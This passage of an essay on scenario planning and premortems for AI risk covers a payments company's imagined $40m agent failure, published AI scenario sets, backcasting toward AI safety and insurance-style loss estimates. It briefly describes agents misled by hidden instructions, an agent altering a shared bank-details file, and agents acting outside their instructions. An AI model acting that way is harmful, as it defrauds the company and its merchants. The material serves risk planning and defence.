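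Next, somebody other than the writer should check whether the story holds together. The arithmetic works, since 16,000 payments of $2,500 make $40m, and 40 runs would not stand out among the 1,600 or so that the company would make over three days. Other steps depend on facts the company can look up, such as whether its banks send payments at weekends and whether an agent can edit the shared file. If an agent can't edit the file, the events of 17 May could not happen, and the writer must find another route or drop the scenario. Finding this out is useful too, because the company now knows which restriction is protecting it and should not remove that restriction to save time.

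The last check is for what the set leaves out. In all eight scenarios the company loses money through payments. None involves leaked customer data, a long outage, or a developer that withdraws the model at a week's notice. All of them take place at one company, although a fault in a popular model could hit its competitors and its banks on the same day. The set also has no scenario in which the agents work well and the company loses business by delaying the launch, so managers could easily conclude that they should never launch.

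### Published sets of AI scenarios

Several public bodies and research institutes have written AI scenarios that a company could borrow from. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is the second edition of a set first drafted in 2023. For the original, more than 70 experts helped build scenarios around five uncertainties, each with two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed combinations whose outcomes didn't make sense together, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. The new edition keeps much the same uncertainties but treats job losses as a sixth, separate from how widely people use AI.

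Technical progress slows in two of its five scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and both score 1 out of 5 for capability. But Slow Burn scores 4 for security, while Open Frontier scores only 2. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best private ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders. A company that watched only the pace of progress would treat the two scenarios as the same. Even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially more capable than today's, so none of the scenarios describes a future in which progress stops.

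The Government Office for Science leaves any new British policy out of all five scenarios so that departments can add one and see what changes. The story above assumes that the payments company has not bought its safeguard, so the company can test the safeguard in the same way.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios with two endings each. Its researchers began with 25 factors, kept nine, and turned them into yes-or-no questions, which gives 512 combinations. They cut these down by looking at pairs and triplets of answers. Each decision to rule out a pair matters a great deal, because it removes a quarter of the total, or 128 combinations. They ruled out, for example, an escalating AI race between the United States and China without AI that can greatly speed up AI research, reasoning that governments would not otherwise see AI as a high enough priority.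 That is debatable, because a government could start a race in the mistaken belief that such AI was close.

Their written rules also contain an inconsistency. The list of questions defines a narrow American lead over China as less than a year, but the explanation for excluding one set of three answers describes it as at least a year. A team that applied the second definition would exclude different combinations.

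Some exclusions had nothing to do with plausibility. The Centre for Future Generations left out worlds in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It states that such worlds are not unlikely, but it wanted to keep the set small and misuse matters more to policymakers. That is reasonable in a set meant to test policy. However, the number of endings with misuse doesn't show how dangerous downloadable models are, just as FEMA's list doesn't show how common terrorism is.

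A third set of scenarios came from a March 2025 workshop in Ottawa with about 30 officials, researchers and people from industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe five futures based on how capable AI becomes, how well people can control it, and how many developers lead the field. They chose the five to draw attention to neglected risks. One is a stall in progress, which they think unlikely, but they pair it with better control than today. The only future in which people cannot control AI is one with systems far beyond human ability. None of the five combines roughly present-day AI with poor control, the combination the payments company has most reason to worry about, since AISI's agents have already acted outside their instructions.

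Dated scenarios also age quickly. In Plateau, one of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, progress has levelled off by late 2026. The Government Office for Science reports that by February 2026 leading models could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time, with early signs that this could rise to tasks lasting weeks. A planner could still use Plateau but would have to change its dates.

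Neither the British office nor the Centre for Future Generations gives its scenarios probabilities. The Centre considered doing so but wanted readers to take each future seriously. Van der Heijden objects more strongly, arguing that probabilities for unique events are meaningless because nobody can justify them. But others can still check a forecaster's record across many such events.

### What the EU expects from developers

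Developers of the most advanced models now have a regulatory reason to write scenarios. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It covers "systemic" risks, which are risks of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

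A developer that signs the code first identifies the systemic risks of its model. It must then write scenarios for each risk, build its risk modelling on them, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The developer must complete the assessment before it puts the model on the European market.

The measure requires the number of scenarios and their level of detail to be "appropriate", but does not specify how the scenarios should differ. A developer could write six scenarios about foreign hackers and none about a careless employee, and still argue that it had complied. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, has published a template with example wording for scenarios about cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The template should save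 developers time, but if they all copy the examples, their scenarios will have the same gaps.

Developers' practices varied widely a few months after the code appeared. In a November 2025 assessment, the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit, credited Anthropic with mapping the people who might cause a catastrophe, their routes of attack and the resulting harms. It found no public safety framework for some other developers. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

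The payments company has no duties under this chapter, because it uses a model but doesn't develop one. It could still ask the model's developer for the scenarios. These would probably help with numbers 3 and 4, which depend on how easily hidden instructions can mislead the model. They would be less useful for number 5, which depends on how the company's own managers check a payment.

### A faster process

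Scenario projects have often taken six months or more, a long time when AI changes every few weeks. Ramirez and colleagues describe how two companies shortened the work by challenging only a few assumptions in their ghost scenarios and using language models for some of the research and writing.

Fazer's planners interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions, which they and the management team narrowed to the three or four that mattered most. Twenty senior staff from departments such as procurement and finance met for two days in March 2024. A month later the planners had about six scenarios, and they dropped the ones that were too similar or did not challenge a core assumption. In one of those they developed, measures against climate change fail and the crops Fazer depends on suffer. Until then the company had treated climate change mainly as a matter of cutting its own emissions.

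Unum Limited, a British insurer that provides employee benefits, began its scenario work in January 2025 and presented the scenarios to executives in March. At a one-day workshop, staff and outsiders, including someone who had recently held a senior post at a competitor, received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI creates skilled jobs or that it destroys jobs on a large scale. Each group had to work out a sequence of events leading to a given set of outcomes in 2040. The company's strategy ran only to 2030, but the later date encouraged people to think more broadly. Unum ended up testing two assumptions, one about AI's effect on jobs and one about government intervention. It kept its ghost scenario and added three alternatives, for a total of four, the same number as a two-axis grid produces.

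Both companies used language models to look for evidence against their assumptions and to turn workshop notes into stories. Unum asked a model to act as a scenario planner and argue for and against an assumption, with links to sources. Its staff then read the sources. Fazer asked why a scenario might be implausible, and had outside experts review the descriptions. Ramirez and colleagues recommend using the model to help develop ideas, but not relying on it for facts.

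They estimate that AI cut the time needed to produce the stories and videos by half at Fazer and by 40% at Unum, but two of the four work at these companies. The savings apply only to the write-up. The assumptions still came from interviews, company documents and a survey of executives, and a language model could not have known them.

For the payments company, a model could quickly draft all eight stories and suggest missing links. It is less suited to choosing the stories, because it would probably suggest the failures people have written about most and miss those that arise from unusual features of the company's own systems. The company should also use a different model from the one behind its agents, because a model may have the same blind spots as the agents built on it.

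### Whether scenario exercises change decisions

Experiments suggest that scenarios can make people less overconfident. Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) reported that people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf's *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013) found in an experiment with graduate students that scenario planning improved decisions and reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently.

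Results with experienced professionals are less clear. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran three field experiments and found no general effect on the experts' confidence. However, the experts judged an investment more favourably after a scenario in which it did well, and less favourably after one in which it did badly. Those who had worked with several scenarios also tended to prefer more flexible options. If this holds elsewhere, the choice of scenarios can influence a decision considerably. Managers at the payments company who read only scenario 4 would probably want tighter control of bank details, while those who read only scenario 5 would probably want better training for the people who approve payments.

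It is harder to show that scenario planning makes companies more profitable. *Corporate Foresight and Its Impact on Firm Performance* (René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum, 2018) assessed how well large firms were prepared for the future in 2008 and compared their results in 2015. The best-prepared firms were 33% more profitable than the average. But the study covered foresight in general, not just scenarios, and well-managed firms may be both more profitable and more likely to plan ahead.

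Some exercises fail outright, including one that Gerard Hodgkinson and George Wright ran as consultants to a management team and published an account of in 2002. According to *Towards a Technology of Foolishness* (Jacobs and Statler, 2004), managers responded with open scepticism or withdrew, and the atmosphere became hostile. Hodgkinson and Wright saw these reactions as defences against stress. The scenarios showed the managers serious threats to their business and no obviously good way to respond.

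Jacobs and Statler suggest a more playful approach. In 2001 the strategy team of a European telecoms company used more than 3,000 toy construction pieces to build a model of the business and its surroundings. They acted out "what if" questions, for example by removing a competitor from the model. This was a single workshop with no comparison group, so we can't tell from it whether play would have helped Hodgkinson and Wright's managers.

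Van der Heijden describes a more ordinary failure, in which a workshop produces interesting futures and ends with everyone asking "So what?" Fazer found that scenarios were too easily put aside unless they were part of its regular strategy reviews, so it required each of its businesses to list the main issues it would face in every scenario. The payments company could ask the manager responsible for each step in scenario 4 whether the precaution beside it exists and, if not, what it would cost to add.

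## Reasoning back from an imagined outcome

The story of the holiday-weekend theft started with the launch of the agents and moved forward to a $40m loss. A team can also start from the loss and ask what led to it.

### Treating the future as finished

A manager who asks "What could go wrong with the AI agents?" will probably hear "fraud" or "a software bug". If the manager instead asks people to imagine that the agents lost $40m last May and explain how it happened, they have to give more detail, such as who was on duty, why the automatic check let the payments through and why nobody noticed for three days.

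Weick claimed that people explain an event more fully when they treat it as finished. A planner can be vague about several possible endings while the outcome is still open, but once the ending is fixed, the planner only has to work out what led to it. As Butcher notes in *Karl Weick Embracing Curiosity in the Face of Uncertainty*, Weick was best known for his work on "sensemaking". The term covers the ways people work out what is going on around them.

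Pitsis and colleagues (2003), in *Constructing the Olympic Dream*, studied a project whose managers reasoned back from an imagined outcome. The project was a large piece of infrastructure for the 2000 Sydney Olympics, built on a fast schedule and too unusual to plan strategically in advance. The researchers analysed the project leaders' meetings, interviewed people in and around the project, and followed the press coverage. They identified several methods the managers used, including "playing end games", "workshopping" and "strange conversations".

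The project succeeded overall, and most of its problems were social, not technical. Pitsis and colleagues think even the most strategic plan can't account for such social problems. That may be too pessimistic, since people outside the project might have raised some of these problems if the leaders had invited them to the workshops. One successful project also doesn't show that future-perfect thinking made the difference, because there was no similar, conventionally run project to compare it with.

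### Four exercises

| Exercise | What the team takes as fact | Question | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premortem | The plan has failed | Why did it fail? | A plan exists and can still change |
| Success exercise | The plan has worked | Why did it work? | The team has listed the dangers but not what success depends on |
| Backcasting | A wanted future has arrived | Which steps led to it? | The goal is clear, but there is no plan yet |
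| Reverse stress test | The organisation has collapsed | What could have brought it down? | The organisation needs to know whether it would survive |

The American psychologist Gary Klein developed the **premortem**. The leader asks what did go wrong, as if the project had already failed, instead of what might go wrong, as in an ordinary review (Klein, 2007, *Performing a Project Premortem*). The steps below follow *The Pre-Mortem*, a training handout based on Klein's 2003 book *The Power of Intuition*.

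1. Everyone learns the plan beforehand.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed completely and embarrassingly, but that nobody knows why.
3. Each person spends three minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure.
4. The team goes round the table, with each person reading out one reason at a time, until every list is empty.
5. The team changes the plan to deal with the two or three most worrying reasons and sets a second meeting for the rest.
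6. Someone brings the list back every three or four months, in case any of the problems are starting to appear.

Organisations run premortems differently. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, sets the failure two years ahead and has people describe what it looks like before they discuss causes. Contractors at US nuclear sites allow up to 20 minutes for writing, according to EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017). They forbid talking during this time, because the most vocal people tend to set the direction in ordinary brainstorming. They also recommend holding the exercise early, when the team can still change course and people feel less guilty about criticising the plan, before colleagues have put months of work into it.

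**Success exercise.** The steps are the same, except that the leader announces a success. Researchers have called it a "promortem" and a "preparade", and Klein teaches a version called the Success Scan in ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*. Once the reasons are listed, the team can ask whether the plan secures each one or leaves it to luck. If someone at the payments company writes "no criminal gang took an interest in us", the company has found that its plan depends on something the company cannot control.

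**Backcasting** can begin without a plan, unlike a success exercise, in which a team explains why an existing plan worked. The team describes the future it wants, with a date, and asks what must have been in place just before. It repeats the question for each earlier point until it reaches something it can do today.

Suppose the payments company wants to be able to reverse any wrong payment within a day from its launch on 1 February 2027. It needs recall agreements with its banks, and if those take six months to negotiate, talks must begin by 1 August 2026. A team that works this out in October 2026 has already missed that date. It could postpone the launch or begin with the banks that already allow recalls. If it had planned forward from October, it might have listed "negotiate with banks" without noticing that the talks would run past the launch date.

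A **reverse stress test** starts with a bank's failure and works back to possible causes, whereas an ordinary stress test starts with a shock, such as a fall in house prices, and calculates the loss. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators asked banks to run reverse tests as well as ordinary ones. The bank first defines the point at which it could no longer operate, which may come before its money runs out because depositors and lenders leave early. It then looks for events, or combinations of events, that would bring it to that point. Finally, it judges how plausible they are and changes its business or its reserves if the danger is too great.

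Suppose that losing $120m in a year would force the payments company to close. In the holiday-weekend story, the gang made 16,000 payments averaging $2,500, for a loss of $40m. If the payments had averaged $7,500, the loss would have been $120m, and most could still have stayed below the $10,000 approval limit. A team that had already settled on a loss of $40m would have had little reason to check whether the same attack could close the company.

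### A premortem at the payments company

In November 2026, three months before the launch, the company brings eight people together. They include the engineer who built the agents, a fraud analyst, the head of customer support and the payments manager who will approve large payments. The group also includes a "wild card", EFCOG's name for an experienced person from outside the project. The leader announces that it is December 2027, that the company has lost $40m and that it has shut the agents down for good.

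The fraud analyst's first reason is that criminals became more skilful. The engineer's is that the developer released a new version of the model in June. Both are plausible, but the company can't act on either. The leader asks what the company did or failed to do in each case. The engineer then changes their reason to "we accepted the new version without repeating our trials", which the company can prevent.

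The payments manager has written, "I had two minutes for each approval." The company expects 200,000 runs a year, or about 550 a day. If one run in ten includes a payment above $10,000, there would be about 55 approvals a day. A proper check takes ten minutes, so the approvals would take about nine hours a day, but the plan sets aside two hours.

Nobody had done this sum before. Everyone knew that a person would approve the large payments and had counted that as a precaution.

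| | Plan before the premortem | Plan afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | One manager, for two hours a day | Two trained staff, for up to five hours a day each |
| What they check | The amount | The amount, the account and any recent change to the account |
| If the queue is too long | Not covered | The remaining payments wait until the next day |
| Test before launch | None | A full day's approvals, with some deliberately wrong payments among them |

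The company also makes the head of operations responsible and sets a deadline of 15 January 2027. Without a named person and a date, it would probably not act on the finding.

The change helps in the company's scenarios 1 and 5, where a manager approves one large payment to the wrong account. It doesn't help in scenario 4, where the payments are too small to need approval, so the company still needs its other precautions.

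A team that imagines only failures after a launch may also become too cautious. Klein's course includes a "Double-Barreled" version for weighing risk against inaction. The payments company could hold a second round in which the team imagines that it delayed the launch for a year, gave up the $10m gain and lost customers to a competitor.

### Theories of victory

People who work on the largest risks from AI have their own version of backcasting. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, uses the term "theory of victory" for a description of how humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, including the last steps to that outcome. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction, a permanent loss of human power over the future, or a lasting dystopia. A threat model, by contrast, describes how such a catastrophe comes about.

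Convergence Analysis argues that theories of victory may be more useful than threat models for judging strategies, because aiming for one outcome is simpler than avoiding many. Researchers have published much less about theories of victory. But a strategy built for one kind of victory may be useless if events take another course. For example, a theory that assumes AI will be easy to make safe offers no guidance if making it safe turns out to be hard.

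Convergence Analysis suggests that a theory of victory should be plausible, should help people decide what to do, and should be sustainable. The last condition is about risk that continues year after year. A 1% chance of catastrophe every year adds up to about a 63% chance over a century:

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

If the annual risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk would never reach 2%. A theory in which the world only holds the annual risk at a low level is therefore incomplete. Holding it there could still be a sensible first stage if it gives people time to find something better.

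The best-known plan of this kind for an AI laboratory is probably *The Checklist* (2024), by Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic. Bowman set out what Anthropic, or a developer in a similar position, would need to achieve for the arrival of AI far more capable than humans to go well. He was giving a personal view and expected most people at Anthropic to disagree with at least a few major points.

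Bowman divided the future into three chapters. In the first, no model could yet replace people in every job that can be done remotely. In the second, models could do so, and they would also do much of the safety research. In the third, models would be broadly superhuman, and a laboratory that had not solved the main safety problems by then probably could not recover from a major mistake.

Bowman wrote the chapters in chronological order but often found the tasks for the first one by looking ahead to the others. One such task was keeping research findings secret, which might matter little in the first chapter but would probably matter a great deal in the second. Secrecy is hard to achieve because departing staff can carry findings in their heads, so Bowman concluded that laboratories should start early, if only for practice. The same reasoning applied to safety tests. A good test takes many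 attempts to develop, so the tests for each level of danger had to be ready by the time models reached the level below it.

The Checklist also describes a thought experiment that any organisation could use. Bowman imagined another developer adopting Anthropic's safety policy and having it applied by someone who thought the dangers were mostly nonsense. A well-written policy should still keep that developer safe, or at least make any failure obvious to outsiders. The payments company could ask whether its approval rules would still work under a manager who found them pointless.

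Critics objected that the plan was least developed in its middle stage, where AI systems take over much of the safety work. A backcast is only as sound as its weakest step, and this one depends on whether anyone can trust research done by a system whose safety is still in question. A reply posted under *The Checklist* proposed a different ending. Developers would aim for AI systems whose judgement people could trust at least as much as that of well-regarded humans, then hand the remaining problems to them. They would also try to secure more than three years before competition forced anyone to build much more powerful systems, which would make buying time a central task.

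Later writing has changed the imagined outcome again. In a 2025 post on its alignment research blog, Anthropic considered it unlikely that researchers would understand alignment (whether a model's aims are the ones its developer intended) well enough in time, and even less likely that they would know if they had succeeded. A laboratory that accepts this has to work back from an acceptable future in which it is still unsure whether its models are safe, rather than one in which it has proved they are. Carlsmith's essay series, which includes *Giving AIs safe motivations*, follows the usual order for a backcast. It first defines what it would mean to solve the alignment problem, then outlines a route that relies heavily on AI systems doing safety research, and then turns to technical methods.

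The Checklist is partly out of date because Anthropic has since rewritten the safety policy whose levels Bowman used to mark progress. When a step in the chain changes, a planner has to work back from the imagined outcome again to check whether the earlier steps still lead to it.

### Whether premortems find the right problems

Researchers have tested the premortem more than theories of victory, although Collins, in *The premortem*, calls the academic literature thin. Much of the technique's reputation comes from one result in a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. People who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen.

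As Collins points out, the three researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. A team that lists 13 reasons instead of ten has done better only if some of the extra three are worth acting on. Yet Klein wrote in 2007 that the technique "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". This stronger version of the claim has spread, and EFCOG wrote in a report that studies have shown an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks.

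The comparison was also between a certain event and a possible one, so the benefit may come more from the certainty than from the past tense. A leader who says "suppose this might have failed" could lose that benefit.

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff's 2016 experiment came closer to testing whether the reasons were right. As Collins describes it, the researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

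The plan came from a real case, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method the team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both, and they suggested better changes to the plan. They were also more likely to name the serious problems that had surprised people in the real case. This is the best evidence that a premortem can find the right problems, but it comes from a single case, and 101 people would have formed only about 20 teams of that size.

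The premortem compares less favourably with other structured methods. In one experiment, 72 people from university organisations reviewed their own group's plan for an engineering task. Some used a premortem and some imagined the worst case, and the two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons and solutions they produced. In a later experiment with 82 people and an unfamiliar, complex plan, the premortem produced more reasons. A company that already runs a careful worst-case exercise may therefore gain little by switching to a premortem.

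The longest record of practical use comes from Savannah River, an American nuclear site. EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems held there over almost eight years. Each took about three hours, and participants identified 1,232 risks in total, an average of 32 per premortem. The projects later entered 425 risks in their formal registers, and 313 of these (74%) had come from premortems.

The 74% partly reflects the order of the methods, because the review came second and could be credited only with risks the premortem had missed. If the contractors had done the review first, it might have found most of the risks. The two methods also found similar proportions of high, moderate and low risks, so the premortem was not especially good at finding the worst ones. These were the users' own records, with no comparison group, but they show that a team can produce a long list in a morning and that a second method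 still finds more.

### Whether anyone changes the plan

A premortem usually makes people less confident. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (2010), Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak. According to Collins, students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence as those who listed pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

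In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students given a plan for responding to a security breach at a university. Confidence fell more after a premortem than after a success exercise or an unrelated task. A second experiment with 43 students found no significant difference between doing the premortem alone and doing it in a group, though a sample that small could easily miss one.

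Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident. The students judged plans on paper, so nobody could compare their confidence with a result. A premortem could also lead a nervous team to abandon a good plan.

Evidence about what people do afterwards is mixed. In a field trial, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed exercises, half using a premortem and half using the standard military method of reviewing a plan. Teams using the premortem committed fewer fouls, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer to plan or act. The tasks were short, and teams could use what they had learned within minutes.

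Plans are harder to change when people have become attached to them, and adding a remedy is easier than removing a feature somebody wants to build. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed 68 people in ten teams through a year-long project to make a computer game. Early in the project, the teams came up with an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complex, for example because it had too many levels, but surprisingly few teams scaled back their designs.

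The largest set of studies, reported in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer), points to another problem. It consists of three experiments and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball or American football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Some then imagined doing badly and gave reasons. Depending on the study, others imagined doing well, imagined an unspecified result or did nothing.

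Those who imagined doing badly became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined doing well. But they also put more blame on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

These individuals worked alone on personal goals, with no leader asking them to change a plan. For some of the tasks, blaming luck was also reasonable, since nobody at home can affect a basketball game. An organisation might do better, but people in a meeting could easily blame outside causes too, as the payments company did when its first two reasons were skilful criminals and a new model. The leader should therefore ask what the company itself did.

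Experienced users are more enthusiastic. Miller, who led a team that reviewed American military concepts between 2002 and 2007, recalls a couple of dozen reviews in which the premortem always taught the team and its sponsors something new. That is a useful recommendation, but a team can learn something new without changing its plan. Wright (2005) argues in *The role of scenarios as prospective sensemaking devices* that scenarios should help managers make sense of events instead of steering their decisions. By that standard, learning something new would be enough, at least for scenarios. A company with a launch date three months away needs more than that, and it can judge its premortem by comparing the plan before and after.

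### Why the exercise cannot supply a frequency

The payments company might hope to use its premortem to estimate how often a serious failure will happen. It can't, because everyone in the room agreed at the start that the failure had happened. At best, the team can estimate how the blame would be divided. If F is the number of serious failures a year and w is the share caused by rushed approvals, then

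$$F_{\text{approvals}}=w\times F$$

Suppose the team decides that rushed approvals would cause a quarter of all serious failures. The engineer who earlier expected 0.2 failures a year would then expect 0.05 a year from this cause, or one every twenty years. Someone who started from the uniform prior and expected 200 a year would expect 50 from it. The premortem has helped them agree on w, but their forecasts still differ by a factor of a thousand.

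The length of the list doesn't measure a project's risk either. A team that writes down 60 reasons may have a riskier project than a team that writes down 11, or it may simply have had more people or more time.

The exercise can also distort people's sense of how often serious events happen. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review of the research, describes how people find an event more predictable once they know it has happened. They recall the facts that fit the outcome and build an explanation around them. A premortem relies on this habit to produce fuller explanations, so it may also produce the same bias.

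Knowing one outcome can also affect predictions about the next. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff described scientific experiments to their participants. People who were told an experiment's result gave a higher probability that a repeat would match it than people for whom the result was still open. In 2021 Chen and colleagues repeated the study with 608 people and again found the effect, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, a record of replications. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations, so a typical person who knew the result would give a higher probability than about 65% of those who did not.

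The people in those experiments believed the result was real, whereas everyone in a premortem knows the failure is invented, so the effect could be weaker. But the premortem studies suggest it doesn't disappear. In the experiment by Keysor and colleagues, students who had read the same plan ended up with different levels of confidence depending on whether they had imagined failure or success. In the study by Veinott and colleagues, confidence fell and then rose again within one exercise, although nobody had learned how often such plans fail.

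The company should therefore collect each person's probability estimates separately, before the premortem. People can revise their estimates afterwards if the discussion taught them a new fact, but not because a colleague vividly described ruined merchants. The payments manager's two hours a day would justify a revision, because the approvals would be rushed whether or not anyone had imagined a disaster.

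## Putting probabilities and losses on events that have never happened

People who have just imagined a disaster may be poor judges of how often it would happen. Carpenter and colleagues propose a process, which they call dark speculation, that gives the two jobs to different people. One group writes detailed stories of catastrophes involving AI. A separate group of underwriters, who assess and price risks for insurers, then estimates how often each event would happen and how much damage it would do.

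### How the process works

An agency, which could be a government body, a non-profit or an insurer, writes a story about a hypothetical event. Underwriters estimate the event's frequency and cost, and also update their estimates for events that have happened. The agency combines the figures, publishes them with the story, and starts on another.

A scenario has to be specific enough for an underwriter to price. In one example from Carpenter and colleagues, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway one winter morning. It reaches 20 carriages on five lines, and 5,000 people ride in them before the system shuts down. An underwriter could estimate medical costs from those details, but not from "a chemical attack in New York".

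The mathematical model extends the insurers' formula for total losses:

$$X_t=\alpha t+\sigma w(t)-\sum_{n=1}^{N_t}Z_n$$

X_t is like a bank balance after t years, with a steady trend (αt), small random movements (σw(t)) and occasional sudden drops. N_t is the number of drops so far, and Z_n is the size of the nth drop. In Dark speculation, Carpenter and colleagues consider only the drops and deliberately leave out harm that builds up slowly, so a gradual rise in small frauds would not appear in their estimate.

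Underwriters can put a frequency (λ) and an average loss (ξ) on observed and imagined events, but not on unimagined ones, so the estimate is

$$\sum_{\text{observed}}\lambda\,\xi\;+\;\sum_{\text{imagined}}\lambda\,\xi$$

Each round adds a term to the imagined sum.

### The Atlanta bomb and other precedents

Carpenter and colleagues took their format from the US government's annual survey of terrorism insurers, which in 2024 used the scenario of the radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024), larger American insurers estimated they would pay $3.6bn, some foreign insurers $0.7bn, and "captive" insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves, $5.8bn. The total of about $10.1bn excludes small insurers and liability claims. Liability claims are hard to predict, but they made up about 12% of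 losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The survey has included an imagined attack every year since 2017. The two latest appear in the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Insurers put the cost of an attack in Newark, New Jersey, at about $1.5bn, and that of a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, at about $14.6bn, nearly 90% of it from cyber losses. Much the same insurers answered both questions, so the tenfold difference comes from the choice of scenario.

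In each case the Treasury asked what the attack would cost but not how often to expect one, so the survey is a precedent only for estimating losses, the easier half of the proposal.

Commercial modellers have tried to estimate probabilities, which is harder than estimating losses. In 2002 RMS, a company that models catastrophes for insurers, developed a terrorism model that later covered 35 types of attack. It stated results as annual chances, such as a 1% chance of losing $100m or more. With so few attacks to count, such figures must depend heavily on judgement.

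Nuclear engineers had a better starting point because they could estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. In 1957 an American study of three imagined reactor accidents estimated between zero and 3,400 deaths. The Rasmussen Report of 1975 was the first to apply probabilistic risk analysis to reactor meltdowns, according to the U.S. Treasury. It found accidents were more likely than people had believed but would do much less harm outside the plant. For years afterwards, however, reviews of individual plants left out deliberate attacks. A company can test repeatedly for an AI agent paying the same staff twice, which makes that error more like a faulty pump, whereas a gang that studies the company's defences is closer to the attacks those reviews left out.

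### A total for three imagined events

Suppose an insurer covers the payments company and many of its competitors. One team writes three stories, and the underwriters return these invented figures:

| Imagined event | Frequency per year | Loss | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gang changes merchants' bank details at one company | 0.02 | $40m | $0.8m |
| A faulty model update hits many companies on the same day | 0.005 | $500m | $2.5m |
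| Failures of AI agents shut down a national payment system | 0.001 | $5bn | $5m |
| Total | 0.026 | | $8.3m |

In about 97% of years, none of the three events would happen and the insurer would lose nothing. The national shutdown is the rarest of the three but accounts for 60% of the average annual loss and about 95% of the variance, the usual measure of how widely annual losses vary around their average.

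Now suppose another analyst does no organised speculation but has a 30% chance of noticing each event anyway. Carpenter and colleagues use π for this chance and calculate the analyst's average error as

$$(\pi-1)\sum\lambda\,\xi=(0.3-1)\times \$8.3\text{m}=-\$5.81\text{m}$$

The analyst's average estimate would be $2.49m, $5.81m less than the underwriters' total. The analyst would also expect losses to vary less from year to year than the underwriters do.

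The $8.3m total is much less certain than it looks. It falls to $3.8m if the national shutdown happens once in 10,000 years, and rises to $53.3m if the shutdown happens once in 100 years. An error of a factor of ten in either direction would be unsurprising for an event with no history, and the other two estimates could be wrong as well.

### What the estimate is compared with

The $5.81m is the gap between the analyst's estimate and the speculators' own. Carpenter and colleagues treat this gap as the analyst's error and assume that the analyst cannot improve on the speculators' figure, but nobody knows the true average.

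If the shutdown happens once in 10,000 years, the true total is $3.8m. The underwriters' estimate of $8.3m is then $4.5m too high, and the analyst's $2.49m is $1.31m too low. The analyst's is closer, but the formula would still give an error of $5.81m. If the shutdown happens once in 100 years, both estimates are far too low and the underwriters' is closer. The underwriters' speculation gives the better estimate only if the true total is above about $5.4m, halfway between the two estimates.

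Carpenter and colleagues go too far when they write that even biased speculation is better than none, as long as it produces new scenarios. They can reasonably reply that an analyst who overlooks an event in effect gives it a frequency of zero, which is wrong for anything that can happen. An underestimate may also hurt an insurer more than an overestimate. That is a good reason to be cautious, but it doesn't make the higher estimate more accurate.

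They also allow for mistakes in the underwriters' loss estimates and acknowledge that without a real catastrophe there is "no reality check". However, they assume these mistakes average out to zero, making the total less precise without pushing it up or down.

Waiting to see what happens would not soon show whether the table's probabilities are right. If they are, there is about a 77% chance that none of the three events will happen in ten years. If the shutdown is ten times as frequent as the table says, that chance is still about 70%. Forecasters can build a track record on more common events, but a good record there may not carry over to a national shutdown.

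### Events outside the total

The $8.3m still excludes events that nobody has imagined. Each new story adds to the figure, so an insurer that commissions 30 stories will report a higher total than one that commissions three, even if they cover the same companies. Insurers should therefore publish the list of events beside the total, and readers should not take a year-on-year rise as a sign that the world has become more dangerous.

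Carpenter and colleagues note that people who speculate regularly may become overconfident and underestimate what they have missed, while someone who has never tried may assume that the unknown risk is huge. One rough check is to see, after every real incident, whether it was already on the list. If the team had listed only two of the last ten incidents beforehand, its total probably leaves out a lot.

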